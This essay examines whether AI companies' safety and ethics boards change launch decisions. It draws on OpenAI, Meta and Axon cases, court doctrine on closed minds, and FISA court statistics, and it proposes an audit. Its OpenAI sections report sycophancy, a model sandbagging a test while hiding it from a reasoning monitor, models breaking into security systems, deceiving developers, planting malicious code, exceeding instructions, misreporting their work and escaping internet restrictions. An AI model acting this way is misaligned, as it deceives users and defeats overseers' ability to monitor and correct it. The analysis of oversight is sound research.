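Altman testified on 12 May. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him describing himself as "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". These answers defend his character in general, and neither report includes a reply about the joint board. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to weaken a competitor.

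According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, argued that a company that promises to put safety before profit has to hold the reviews its own rules require. He objected to the skipped reviews as a failure of process, so his objection would apply even to a model that turned out to be harmless.

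The trial didn't settle any of this. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year limit for filing his suit. They did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). PBS reported that she dismissed the case and that Musk vowed to appeal. Even a ruling on the merits might not have covered the joint board, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a profit-making company.

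OpenAI's directors had tried a more drastic remedy long before the trial, when they dismissed Altman in November 2023. Former directors testified that the reasons included his "resistance to board oversight", and the joint board was only part of their complaint. After the dismissal, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. The directors had the formal power to remove him, but they could have lost the company by using it.

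In Murati's case the review took place because a senior executive doubted what the chief executive had told her. A junior employee told by the chief executive that the lawyers had approved an exemption would probably not have checked.

Leaving out a few systems can remove a disproportionate share of the review's value. In the worked model, all of that value comes from the 17% of systems that reviewers flag. If a company kept exactly those systems from its board, it would gain nothing from reviewing the other 83%, however thoroughly. Nobody can predict perfectly what reviewers will flag, but people who already call a feature controversial can guess fairly well.

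### Meta's automated reviews

A company can also decide openly that most of its products don't need human reviewers. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for products such as Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Until then, employees had assessed nearly all new features for privacy risks, harm to minors and the spread of harmful content, and had to approve them before launch.

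Under the new procedure, a product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases, software would immediately produce a list of risks and requirements, and the team itself would confirm that it had met the requirements. People would review a project if it raised new risks or if the team asked for their opinion.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, and that people would still handle new and complicated ones. But NPR's documents showed that the company was also considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

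Meta's argument is reasonable if it can tell in advance which projects are risky. Suppose people review one system in ten and the others launch unchecked. If the company chooses that tenth at random, the review in the worked model is worth 2.3 instead of 23. If the sorting sends half of all unsafe systems to human reviewers, the review is worth 15.5, so the company keeps two thirds of the value for a tenth of the work. Meta's software may also catch some of the other unsafe systems. The questionnaire is the weak point because the people who describe the risks in it want to launch. They may also honestly miss a problem that an outsider would notice.

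### A warning without formal weight

Reviewers may be allowed to examine a system but have no recognised way to stop it. This happened to some of OpenAI's own testers in April 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o, which it had launched the year before after a week of testing.

The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review. It gives only OpenAI's side, but it is unusually frank, and the company had little to gain by falsely claiming to have ignored a warning.

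OpenAI checked such updates with automated tests of skills like mathematics, coding and conversation, and with separate safety tests that could block a launch. Experienced employees also talked to the model, in what staff called "vibe checks". Finally, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and users seemed to like it. But some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' unease, but launched it because users had responded well.

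The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The trial with users also counted these ratings, so if the model had learned to flatter people, the trial would make that fault look like an improvement. The automated tests didn't check for flattery, so the human testers were the most likely to notice it.

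But a vague feeling isn't always a good reason to stop. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. If unsafe systems made them uneasy only twice as often as safe ones, then in the worked model their unease would be too weak to justify stopping a launch. The company could also withdraw an update much more easily than most products can be recalled, so a mistaken launch would do less harm.

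Even so, OpenAI could have asked the testers to spend a few more days finding out what felt wrong before deciding whether to launch. The delay would have done little harm, since the company had planned a subtle update and hadn't announced it in advance.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

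OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can block a launch. It committed to acting on qualitative evidence even when the measurements look good, and it added tests for sycophancy. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

Under the new rules, a tester's unease is an accepted reason to stop a launch. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers have to be uneasy, or who decides whether their concern is serious enough. If the same managers weighed the same vague warning against the same enthusiastic ratings, they could still launch, though they would now know what happened last time.

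### An objection the company overrules

Axon's ethics board had more standing than OpenAI's testers. It consisted of outside experts on policing, technology and civil rights who advised the company as a group. Axon had also followed its advice before, agreeing in 2019 not to put facial recognition in police body cameras.

In 2022 Axon proposed a limited pilot of a drone armed with a Taser, which police would use only where they might otherwise have fired a gun. The board voted eight to four against the pilot. Members knew Axon might run it anyway, so they also described the controls it would need.

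On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far more ambitious plan, to develop Taser drones that it could station in schools. Members heard about it shortly beforehand and pleaded with the company to hold back, according to the statement they later published. Three days after the announcement, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company was pausing the project. The next day, nine members made their resignations public. (Schuett and colleagues give the board eleven members, which is one fewer than took part in the vote.)

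Axon asked the board about the pilot, and a majority rejected it, though an executive could reasonably have sided with the four members who supported it. But the board had no chance to examine the plan for schools, which raised questions about children and surveillance that the pilot did not. Axon could not have expected the members who rejected the cautious version to welcome the larger one.

The vote evidently didn't stop Axon, since the company announced a broader plan than the one the board had rejected. It changed course after wide public criticism, and Smith may also have known that members were about to resign. OpenAI likewise gave up adult mode only when it faced lawsuits, technical failures and investors' doubts as well as its council's objection.

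Resignation may therefore be the strongest sanction an advisory board has, because it shows the public that the company ignored its own experts. But members can use it only once, it works best against companies that care about their reputation, and it leaves the company free to choose replacements. Smith regretted that the members had left before Axon could address their questions, which is a fair point if the pause was sincere, but the members had lost confidence that Axon would listen.

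### Restricting GPT-6 Astra

In August and September 2026, OpenAI delayed one model, restricted it and then decided not to release its successor. These are the clearest recent cases of a leading AI company holding back a model, but outsiders can learn little from them about the company's boards.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

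On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached this level. It said that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It released Astra two days later but limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported.

The restriction was probably expensive for OpenAI. It held back defensive cybersecurity functions, and it sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). But it plans to give more defenders access later, so part of the restriction is temporary.

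OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, briefly describes the approval process. An internal staff report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The only board action the card records is the group's recommendation in favour.

The group may still have had a large influence. It could have rejected an earlier plan and asked for the restrictions, or staff could have proposed them because they expected the group to insist. Managers could also have chosen the restrictions without pressure from the group, since a cyberattack by a customer using Astra would have been disastrous for the company. The published recommendation would have been the same in each case.

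The group had a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring to discuss. OpenAI relies partly on software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. In one experiment, testers told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. The software detected this in fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all cases for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such behaviour if the model tried to conceal it. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Astra for the company, said it had limited time and could not complete part of its work on monitoring.

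Other results were reassuring. In a simulated test with very hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. A model that rarely misbehaves is less dangerous, even if its misbehaviour would be harder to detect. But tests showing that it rarely misbehaves are less convincing if it can hide what it is doing. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to release such a model, so a board's discussion could matter here. OpenAI has published the results and the group's conclusion, but not the group's reasons.

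After the release, on 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in every setting. Later that month, the AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out attacks in simulations without permission, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model created fake identities to deceive software developers and inserted malicious code into shared projects. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but a researcher at the institute noted that it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI continued to expand the model's use, and on 29 September it added safety information to the card about "dots", a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

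### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in OpenAI's tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. The model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking permission, or gave a false account of what it had done.

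The model was better in that it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within authorised limits, so somebody had to judge how much unauthorised behaviour was too much.

Stopping the launch also risked hurting OpenAI's business. The announcement came a day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to models from Anthropic, a competitor. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra were evidently not ceremonial, because OpenAI stopped a planned launch over bad results.

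Showing that a board stopped the release is much harder. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* credits the company's safety team with finding the problems. Mint, Rai and the Associated Press don't mention a board objecting, and Mint and Rai don't name the person who made the decision, normally the chief executive or a delegate. The simplest explanation is that managers acted on test results, perhaps before any board had to give an opinion.

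A board might have contributed earlier by helping to set the standards the model had to meet. The rules OpenAI adopted after the sycophantic update made deception a reason to block a launch, and deception was one of the main faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. The company may have learned from its mistake, but no published account connects the two decisions. OpenAI can also change its standards, as it is now doing with its thresholds for the most dangerous capabilities.

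The timing may also have mattered. On 20 September another OpenAI model, still in training, had got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted a public chatbot. The company disclosed this five days later and stopped most work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Earlier in the month, Altman had joined calls for slower AI development. OpenAI would have borne much of the blame that month for knowingly releasing a model that exceeded its instructions. In the worked model, this means that s, the developer's share of the harm, had risen. The same test results might not have stopped the launch a year earlier.

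Jackson approves of the decision but objects that a private company was free to make it alone. Competitors might not show the same restraint, and OpenAI might not show it again when it has more to lose from a delay. OpenAI intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it works on the faults, so its managers will have to decide again whether the model is good enough.

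## How courts tell a closed mind from a leaning

Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI's managers had already settled a launch when a board reviewed it. Judges face the same difficulty with public authorities, but they must rule on it. When the law requires a council or government agency to consider evidence before deciding, people who dislike the result may sue on the ground that it had already made up its mind. But officials nearly always have opinions about their own projects, and few decisions would survive if an opinion were enough to overturn them. Judges have therefore had to say what else a challenger must prove.

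In American environmental cases, courts look for a commitment, such as a signed contract, that tied the agency to one outcome. In cases about American regulations and English planning permission, they try to judge the decision-maker's state of mind.

### Commitments in American environmental law

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects before going ahead. An agency often starts with a short environmental assessment. If this shows no serious harm, the agency issues a "finding of no significant impact". Otherwise it must write a much longer impact statement.

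The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) is purely procedural, as Snowden explains in *Judicial Review and Environmental Analysis Under NEPA*. It forbids only uninformed decisions, so an agency that has properly studied an environmental harm may still cause it. Because the law guarantees only the study, when the study happens matters a great deal.

*Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerned an environmental study that came too late. The Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington state, stopped hunting gray whales in the 1920s, after commercial whaling nearly wiped out the species. Once the whales recovered, the tribe asked the government to seek an international quota of up to five a year. On 22 March 1996 the responsible agency, NOAA, agreed in writing to propose a quota. It published a draft assessment only in August 1997, after opponents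 complained that there was none. In October it signed a second, similar agreement with the tribe, and four days later it issued its final assessment, with a finding of no significant impact.

Two of the three judges ruled that NOAA had made an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources" in March 1996. It could have made its promise conditional on the environmental findings but hadn't, so an unfavorable finding might have forced it to break the agreement. The judges thought it highly likely that this had slanted the assessment. They ordered NOAA to suspend the agreement and prepare a new assessment, which the government would have to prove was objective if anyone challenged it in court.

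The third judge, Andrew Kleinfeld, objected that his colleagues had found no error in the assessment. He also thought NOAA could still have stopped the hunt, because nobody could kill a whale until NOAA issued further regulations. If courts punished agencies for recording what they wanted, he warned, officials would hide their preferences in "the land of winks and nods" and choose report-writers known to agree with them. A company could respond to a strict rule the same way, by keeping its launch plans out of the board's papers and appointing lenient reviewers.

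In the Tenth Circuit's *Davis v. Mineta* (2002), a consultant had promised in its contract what its environmental study would conclude. Local authorities in Utah wanted to build a five-lane road through a park, and one of the cities hired an engineering firm to write the environmental assessment. The contract also required the firm to deliver a signed finding of no significant impact by 25 February 2000.

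The Federal Highway Administration, which had to sign the finding, was not a party to this contract, but the judges still held it responsible. It had taken part throughout, knew that a finding existed before the public had commented on the revised assessment, and left faults uncorrected after a law firm pointed them out. One fault was that the assessment seriously considered only the planned road or no road.

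The challengers won a temporary halt to construction. Utah's transport department argued that delay would be expensive, but the judges gave this limited weight because the state bodies had "jumped the gun" by signing contracts that assumed approval. In the worked model's terms, the department could not rely on a cancellation cost it had largely created itself.

The same court rejected a claim of predetermination in *Forest Guardians v. U.S. Fish & Wildlife Service*. The Fish and Wildlife Service wanted to release captive-bred falcons in New Mexico under a special rule. Before finishing its assessment, it signed a grant agreement with The Peregrine Fund, a conservation group that shared its preference. One biologist had called the rule "a done deal" in emails.

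In this case, the Tenth Circuit (2010) stated that an agency has predetermined its review only if, before the review is complete, it "irreversibly and irretrievably commits itself" to a plan that depends on a particular result. The biologist had no power to commit the agency. The grant agreement didn't commit it either, because it provided for both outcomes. The service could expand the grant if it adopted the rule; otherwise, the group would do research, breed birds and contact landowners.

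The judges contrasted these emails with an earlier case about Yellowstone National Park. In that case, an assistant secretary who was senior enough for his words to count had told a press conference that the agency was firmly committed to banning snowmobiles, although its study was unfinished.

Appeals courts disagree about whether judges should read such material at all. The Fourth Circuit generally looks only at the quality of the study. It reasons that officials who fear having their emails read in court will argue less frankly and write less down. The Tenth Circuit replied that a study can look sound even though the agency had already committed itself. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on that court, agreed with the result but considered the question still open, since the challengers would have lost either way.

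### What remains after Seven County

The Supreme Court has since told judges to interfere less with environmental reviews. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a May 2025 case about a new 88-mile railway, the court ruled 8–0 that judges owe agencies "substantial" deference and that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects before or after its own, according to Kranz and Perls (2025) in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* adds that an approval may sometimes stand while the agency corrects a faulty study. This could encourage ceremonial reviews, because the agency would redo the study with its approval already in place.

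The dispute was about how much the agency had to study, not whether it had decided in advance, so the commitment test probably still applies. But challengers now face more sceptical judges. ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, reports that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has since declared that the era of searching review is over, or at least should be. Agencies can still lose. Mondaq describes a later case in which a judge struck down a Forest Service plan because the agency had judged the plan's effects without establishing where its temporary roads would go.

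The regulations behind the test are also less secure. The whaling and falcon rulings quoted a White House council's rule that agencies must not use a study to justify "decisions already made". A timeline in Perkins Coie's *Navigating the Future of Environmental Policy* (2025) shows that a court ruled in 2024 that the council had no authority to make rules, and that a presidential order and new proposals from the council followed in 2025. The phrase about irreversible commitments has a firmer basis. *NEPA Without CEQ* traces it to Congress's list of what an impact statement must cover, but that list requires agencies to describe such commitments, not to finish the study before making them. The Tenth Circuit also relied on the general law against arbitrary decisions, which doesn't depend on the council.

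The Supreme Court may soon say more about timing. In March 2026 it agreed to hear a case involving the Air Force, according to NAEP, an association of environmental professionals. According to the National Law Review, opponents argue that the Air Force committed itself to a disposal method and site just by applying to renew a permit.

### Regulators with strong opinions

A person can have a closed mind without having signed anything. In 1977 Michael Pertschuk, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, gave a speech arguing that advertisers exploited children's inexperience. The following spring, the commission proposed restrictions on television advertising to children. Advertisers sued to keep him out of the decision, and a trial judge ruled in their favor.

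The D.C. Circuit reversed that order in *Association of National Advertisers, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1979). It required challengers to show by clear and convincing evidence that Pertschuk had an "unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome. The judges reasoned that rulemaking resembles legislating, and that officials have to form preliminary views and discuss them in public, which they could hardly do if each speech might disqualify them.

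The same court had been much stricter in 1970, when the commission was judging a particular business. The commission had accused the Cinderella Career and Finishing School of falsely advertising that its courses qualified students as airline stewardesses. While the case was pending, an earlier chairman publicly mocked advertisements that promised such a career to people who attended "a charm school". The court overturned the commission's order because a disinterested observer might conclude that the chairman had "in some measure" judged the case beforehand.

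An AI board's work partly resembles both cases. It examines one company's product and particular test results, as the commission did with the school, but it also predicts future harms and weighs them against benefits, as regulators do. The stricter standard protected a school accused of past misconduct. But when a company reviews its own AI system, prejudgement is more likely to harm the public than the company, which may get the approval it wants.

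In 2020 the US Supreme Court rejected a broader test of open-mindedness, saying it "has no basis" in the statute on agency procedure. Government departments had issued interim rules on religious exemptions from a duty to cover contraception, asked for comments, and then made only minor changes. The states challenging the rules argued that nothing showed the departments had kept an open mind. According to *Health Care Law*, a Harvard Law Review article, the court instead checked whether the departments had met the statute's objective requirements, such as giving notice and allowing comments. The ruling means that a consultation can be lawful even if it changes almost nothing, though the case didn't concern the disqualification of an individual official.

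### Predisposition in English law

English judges distinguish between predisposition, which is lawful, and predetermination, which is not. The main case is *R (Lewis) v Redcar and Cleveland Borough Council* (2008). The council had chosen the builder Persimmon as its partner for a large development, and its cabinet had resolved to agree outline terms with the company. The planning committee approved the scheme shortly before local elections. Nine of the 13 members present voted for it, including all seven from the ruling coalition.

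A High Court judge cancelled the permission because an informed observer would have seen a real possibility of bias or predetermination. The Court of Appeal restored it. According to Estates Gazette's *R (on the application of Lewis) v Persimmon Homes Teesside Ltd*, the court reasoned that the coalition members' unanimity didn't show that any of them had a closed mind. They had known the project for a long time and had received a detailed report. Landmark Chambers' *R (Lewis) v Redcar & Cleveland Borough Council* quotes Lord Justice Pill, who said that voters elect councillors to pursue policies, so a court needs "clear pointers" before concluding that their minds were closed. An American judge applying the commitment test would have looked more closely at whether the terms with Persimmon bound the council to grant permission.

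Parliament later gave councillors more protection. Under section 25 of the *Localism Act 2011*, a court may not treat a member of a local authority as having a closed mind "just because" they had earlier done something that indicated their view. The words "just because" still allow the court to consider an earlier statement together with other evidence.

Even an instruction on how to vote may not prove that members had closed minds. In a 2014 case about Lichfield District Council, a committee chairman had emailed such an instruction to members of his party, but the judge found no predetermination, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW. The email wasn't "so strident" that it removed the members' discretion, and their debate had been wide-ranging.

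A second review can also repair a bad first one. In 2021 the chairman of the Isle of Wight's planning committee, who favoured a development, wrongly barred a councillor from a meeting about it. Grodzinski (2024), in *Pride, prejudice, and planning procedure*, explains why the planning permission survived. The judge found the chairman predisposed but saw no clear sign that he had predetermined the decision, and in 2023 the committee had reconsidered it with a proper debate and vote. The judges in the whaling case had less confidence that a new assessment would be enough, because NOAA had already promised the outcome, so they also suspended the agreement when they ordered one.

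### What this means for an AI board

The table applies the courts' reasoning to an AI company. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Evidence | How judges treated it | Similar evidence at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Signed promise of one outcome, dated before the review | Strong evidence in the whaling and road cases | A contract to supply a model in May whatever the tests show |
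| Agreement that provides for either outcome | No commitment in the falcon case | A contract that allows withdrawal after a bad safety finding |
| Public pledge by a senior official | Strong evidence in the Yellowstone case | The chief executive announces a launch |
| Remark by someone without authority | Little weight in the falcon case | An engineer writes that the launch is certain |
| Instruction on how to vote | Not enough in Lichfield, where members could still refuse | An executive tells members to approve |
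| Earlier opinions | Not enough alone for regulators or councillors | A member has praised similar products |
| Unanimous vote | Not enough in Redcar | Every member approves the launch |

Dated commitments, contracts and instructions are therefore better evidence of a closed mind than opinions or unanimity, but their terms matter. An instruction from an executive who decides whether members keep their seats may be harder to refuse than the Lichfield email. A launch date proves less if the company has prepared for a bad result. OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o resembled the falcon agreement because the company could have kept its date by launching the earlier version.

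Commitments are easier for outsiders to check than states of mind, but they can mislead. An executive may be determined to launch without having promised anything. Kleinfeld's objection also applies here, since an organisation can sometimes withdraw from a commitment that seems firm. Altman's promise of adult mode looked much like the Yellowstone pledge, yet OpenAI abandoned the feature five months later.

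These doctrines bind public authorities, not a company's internal board. A customer who believes OpenAI decided on a launch before its Safety Advisory Group met can't use them to have the decision overturned. An outsider would also struggle to find the evidence, because a company can usually keep its board papers private. In the whaling case, by contrast, the government gave the court 172 documents, with passages removed from 17.

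The bar for proving a closed mind is so high that even public authorities can lawfully hold many ceremonial reviews. In the worked model, a developer with a cancellation cost of 150 launches every flagged system, so its review is worth nothing. But the developer could still cancel, so a judge looking for an irreversible commitment would probably find none.

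## Measuring whether a board's deliberation matters

A court deciding whether an official's mind was closed demands strong proof. An auditor can settle for estimating how often a board's findings change what the company does, which is easier. People who judge a board from outside usually quote its approval rate instead, the share of proposals it lets through. The rate is easy to calculate, but it can make a board look more or less influential than it is. A board that approves everything may be a rubber stamp, or it may have forced changes to half of the proposals before approving them.

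### A court that approves nearly everything

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court works largely in secret and decides whether the government may wiretap or search people to gather foreign intelligence. The Department of Justice (2026) reported to Congress that the court handled 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025. The court approved all 250 and changed the proposed order in eight.

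However, the government normally has to show the court a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. If the court raises concerns, the government can revise or drop the proposal before filing a final version. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts therefore starts its count from the proposals, and the letter to Congress gives both sets of figures.

| Applications in 2025 | Counted from final applications | Counted from proposals |
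|---|---|---|
| Total | 250 | 257 |
| Approved without a change to the order | 242 | 157 |
| Approved with changes | 8 | 82 |
| Refused in part | Not listed separately | 15 |
| Refused in full | 0 | 3 |

The court changed 3% of final applications, but it changed or at least partly refused 39% of proposals. The second column of figures also covers a few applications for physical searches alone, but these explain little of the difference. The gap is even wider for business records. The court changed none of the government's three final applications for them, but it had already changed all three as proposals.

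In its report for 2024, the Administrative Office counts an order as changed only if the court altered it in substance, for example by adding a duty to report back, describing the target differently or shortening the surveillance. It counts a proposal as refused if the government dropped it after learning that the court would not grant it. The office leaves out changes that the government made to its own application, even if the court's questions prompted them, so 39% probably understates the court's influence.

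The 2024 report's figures give a rate of about 26% for the same kinds of application. The change in the rate alone doesn't show whether the court became stricter in 2025 or the government sent it weaker proposals.

The comparison with an AI company's board is limited because the government can't lawfully go ahead without the court's order, and the judges don't owe their jobs to the officials who apply. The court's figures show only that a body can approve nearly everything in the end and still change a large share of what it receives.

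### Faults that staff remove first

Even a count of proposals doesn't capture all of a board's influence. In the *anticipation effect*, staff repair or withdraw weak proposals because they expect the board to object.

Suppose three companies each develop 40 systems, seven of which have a serious fault. At the first company, staff submit all 40 and the board stops the seven, so its approval rate is 83%. At the second, staff know what the board looks for, drop the seven faulty systems and submit the other 33, which the board approves. At the third, staff submit all 40, and the board misses the faults and approves them all. The second and third boards both have an approval rate of 100%, but only the third company releases faulty systems.

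There is some evidence that a board can influence projects before it reviews them. The West Midlands police laboratory, for example, reportedly plans its projects with its ethics committee's concerns in mind. But any board that has never refused anything can claim the same influence, so an auditor should ask for proof. It would help to see a dated draft containing a fault that was later removed, or a message in which an engineer says they removed it because of the board. The auditor could also compare proposals from before and after the company created the board.

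A board that refuses nothing for years may also gradually lose its influence, because new staff who have never seen it object have little reason to fear that it will.

A high rate of changes can also mislead, because the changes may be trivial. In the court's statistics, an extra reporting duty and a large cut in the length of the surveillance each count as one modified order. An AI board that asked for a clearer label on every product would have a change rate of 100% without necessarily making any of them safer. An auditor therefore has to read the changes and judge how each one affected the likely harm.

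### An audit in five steps

The audit should begin before the reviews it covers, because people's memories of what they expected change once they know the result.

The auditor starts by dating every commitment to the launch, including announcements, contracts, advertising and executives' promises, and compares these dates with the day the board received its file. This shows roughly how hard it would have been to stop the launch when the board could first object. It doesn't show that the company would have refused to stop. OpenAI promised adult mode three months before it briefed its council, and still dropped the feature. The comparison also leaves out promises that nobody wrote down.

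Before each meeting, the auditor collects a private vote from every member and sealed predictions of the outcome from employees who aren't on the board. Members vote privately again after the meeting. Without this second vote, the auditor couldn't separate changes of mind from the effect of adding more scorers. The NIH's records had this problem because they lacked the reviewers' own later scores. The two votes show whether the discussion changed anyone's mind, but not whether it led to a better decision. They also don't show what members learned from reading the file, unless the auditor collects another vote before members open it. Because voting can itself harden opinions, the auditor should tell members that the first vote is provisional and that no colleague will see it.

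The third step is to record what the review changed. Before submitting the file, the company writes down its intended decision, conditions and date. The auditor then calculates the change rate by comparing this plan with what the company finally does. The rate doesn't show that the board caused the changes, because test results, lawsuits or a rival's launch during the same weeks may have caused them. The auditor should note who first asked for each change and, like the Administrative Office, count separately those that came from the reviewers.

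Next, the auditor traces each objection to a written answer and checks who gave it, when, and whether the company carried out any repair it promised. If the answer is missing or dated after the launch, the decision-maker probably didn't have to deal with the objection. An answer dated before the launch is weaker evidence that they did, because someone can write one without reconsidering anything. If members raised no objections, the auditor can't tell from this check whether the proposals were sound or the members had given up.

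Finally, the auditor submits *seeded cases*, files with a serious defect that the auditor has planted or already knows about. The other steps depend on whatever proposals arrive, and a run of good ones reveals little about how the board would treat a bad one. Seeded cases mostly test whether members notice the defect and object. They can't easily test whether the chief executive would then stop the launch, because the chief executive usually knows which products are real. To judge that, the auditor has to rely on the commitments, the changes and the answers to earlier objections.

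### Forty imaginary reviews

Suppose an auditor follows a board through 40 reviews. The board refuses nothing, but one launch moves to a later date and another to a smaller group of users. The auditor also submits five seeded cases, and the board approves them all.

| Result | Obvious reading | What the numbers allow |
|---|---|---|
| No refusals in 40 reviews | The board never refuses | A true refusal rate of up to about 7% |
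| Two changed decisions in 40 | The board changes 5% of decisions | A true change rate between about 0.6% and 17% |
| Five seeded cases missed out of five | The board never catches serious defects | A true detection rate of up to about 45% |

The last column uses the conventional 95% confidence level. If the true refusal rate were 7.2%, the chance of 40 approvals in a row would be 0.928 to the 40th power, or about 5%. Higher refusal rates would make such a run even less likely, so the auditor can rule them out at this confidence level. Dividing three by the number of reviews gives a quick approximation of the limit, here 7.5%. A board that refuses one proposal in twenty would approve 40 in a row about 13% of the time.

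The board in the worked model, by contrast, flags 17% of systems. If the company halted every flagged system, only about one audit in 1,700 would find a run of 40 without a refusal. An auditor who saw that run would conclude that the company was ignoring flags, or that its proposals or reviewers were very different from those in the model.

The estimate is even less certain when a board has changed two launches in 40 reviews. Its true rate might be one launch in 160 or one in six. More reviews would narrow the range, but a company that releases four major models a year would need ten years to complete even 40.

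Seeded cases provide clearer evidence from fewer files. If a board misses the serious defects planted in five cases in a row, the auditor has good reason to think it catches fewer than half of such defects, because a board that catches half would miss all five only about 3% of the time. A single miss would be weak evidence, because a board that catches half would miss any one defect half of the time.

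This calculation assumes that the planted defects are about as hard to find as real ones and that missing one doesn't make missing the next more likely. If all five involved chemical weapons and the board had no chemist, the five misses would reveal only one gap in the board's expertise. The defects should therefore come from different fields.

### Why accurate predictions don't prove ceremony

Suppose employees also predicted that all 40 launches would go ahead exactly as planned, and were right about 38 of them, or 95%. That accuracy alone would not show that the board's meetings were a formality.

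But someone who knew nothing about the board and always predicted "as planned" would also have scored 95%. If most proposals are sound, most decisions will be easy to predict. Employees may also have read the same test results as the board members. If they see a model fail its safety tests and correctly predict a delay, their accuracy suggests that the board responds to evidence.

Predictions of a board's decisions are more useful if employees make them twice, once before the test results arrive and once after. If the first set is just as accurate as the second, even for systems that later did badly in testing, the results seem to have made no difference to the decisions. If the second set is much more accurate, the decisions probably depended on the results, though perhaps because managers acted on them without the board's help.

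The auditor can also ask employees what the company would do if the tests went badly, which is the most direct way to ask whether the review is ceremonial. If ten employees separately write "launch anyway", they could all be wrong, but their answers would give the auditor a good reason to look closely at the next system that fails a test.

### The 2009 test of research ethics boards

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, once submitted a seeded case to three research ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the US. Many kinds of experiment on people need an IRB's approval before they begin, and some IRBs are private companies that charge for reviews. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a gel for women recovering from surgery.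 The gel matched several of the FDA's published examples of devices that pose a significant risk.

According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's record of its hearing on the test, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the plan was to pour a litre of the gel into each patient's abdomen. The subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, said that GAO had based the study on a real study of a product that the FDA later withdrew because of deaths and infections.

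Two of the boards sent back many questions that GAO's investigators lacked the expertise to answer. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the application. An employee of that board later called the plan "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The third, Coast IRB, asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level. GAO rewrote the form, and the members approved the study 7-0. Their minutes describe the gel as "probably very safe". They had accepted GAO's false claim that the FDA had already cleared it. A search of the agency's public database would have called that claim into question.

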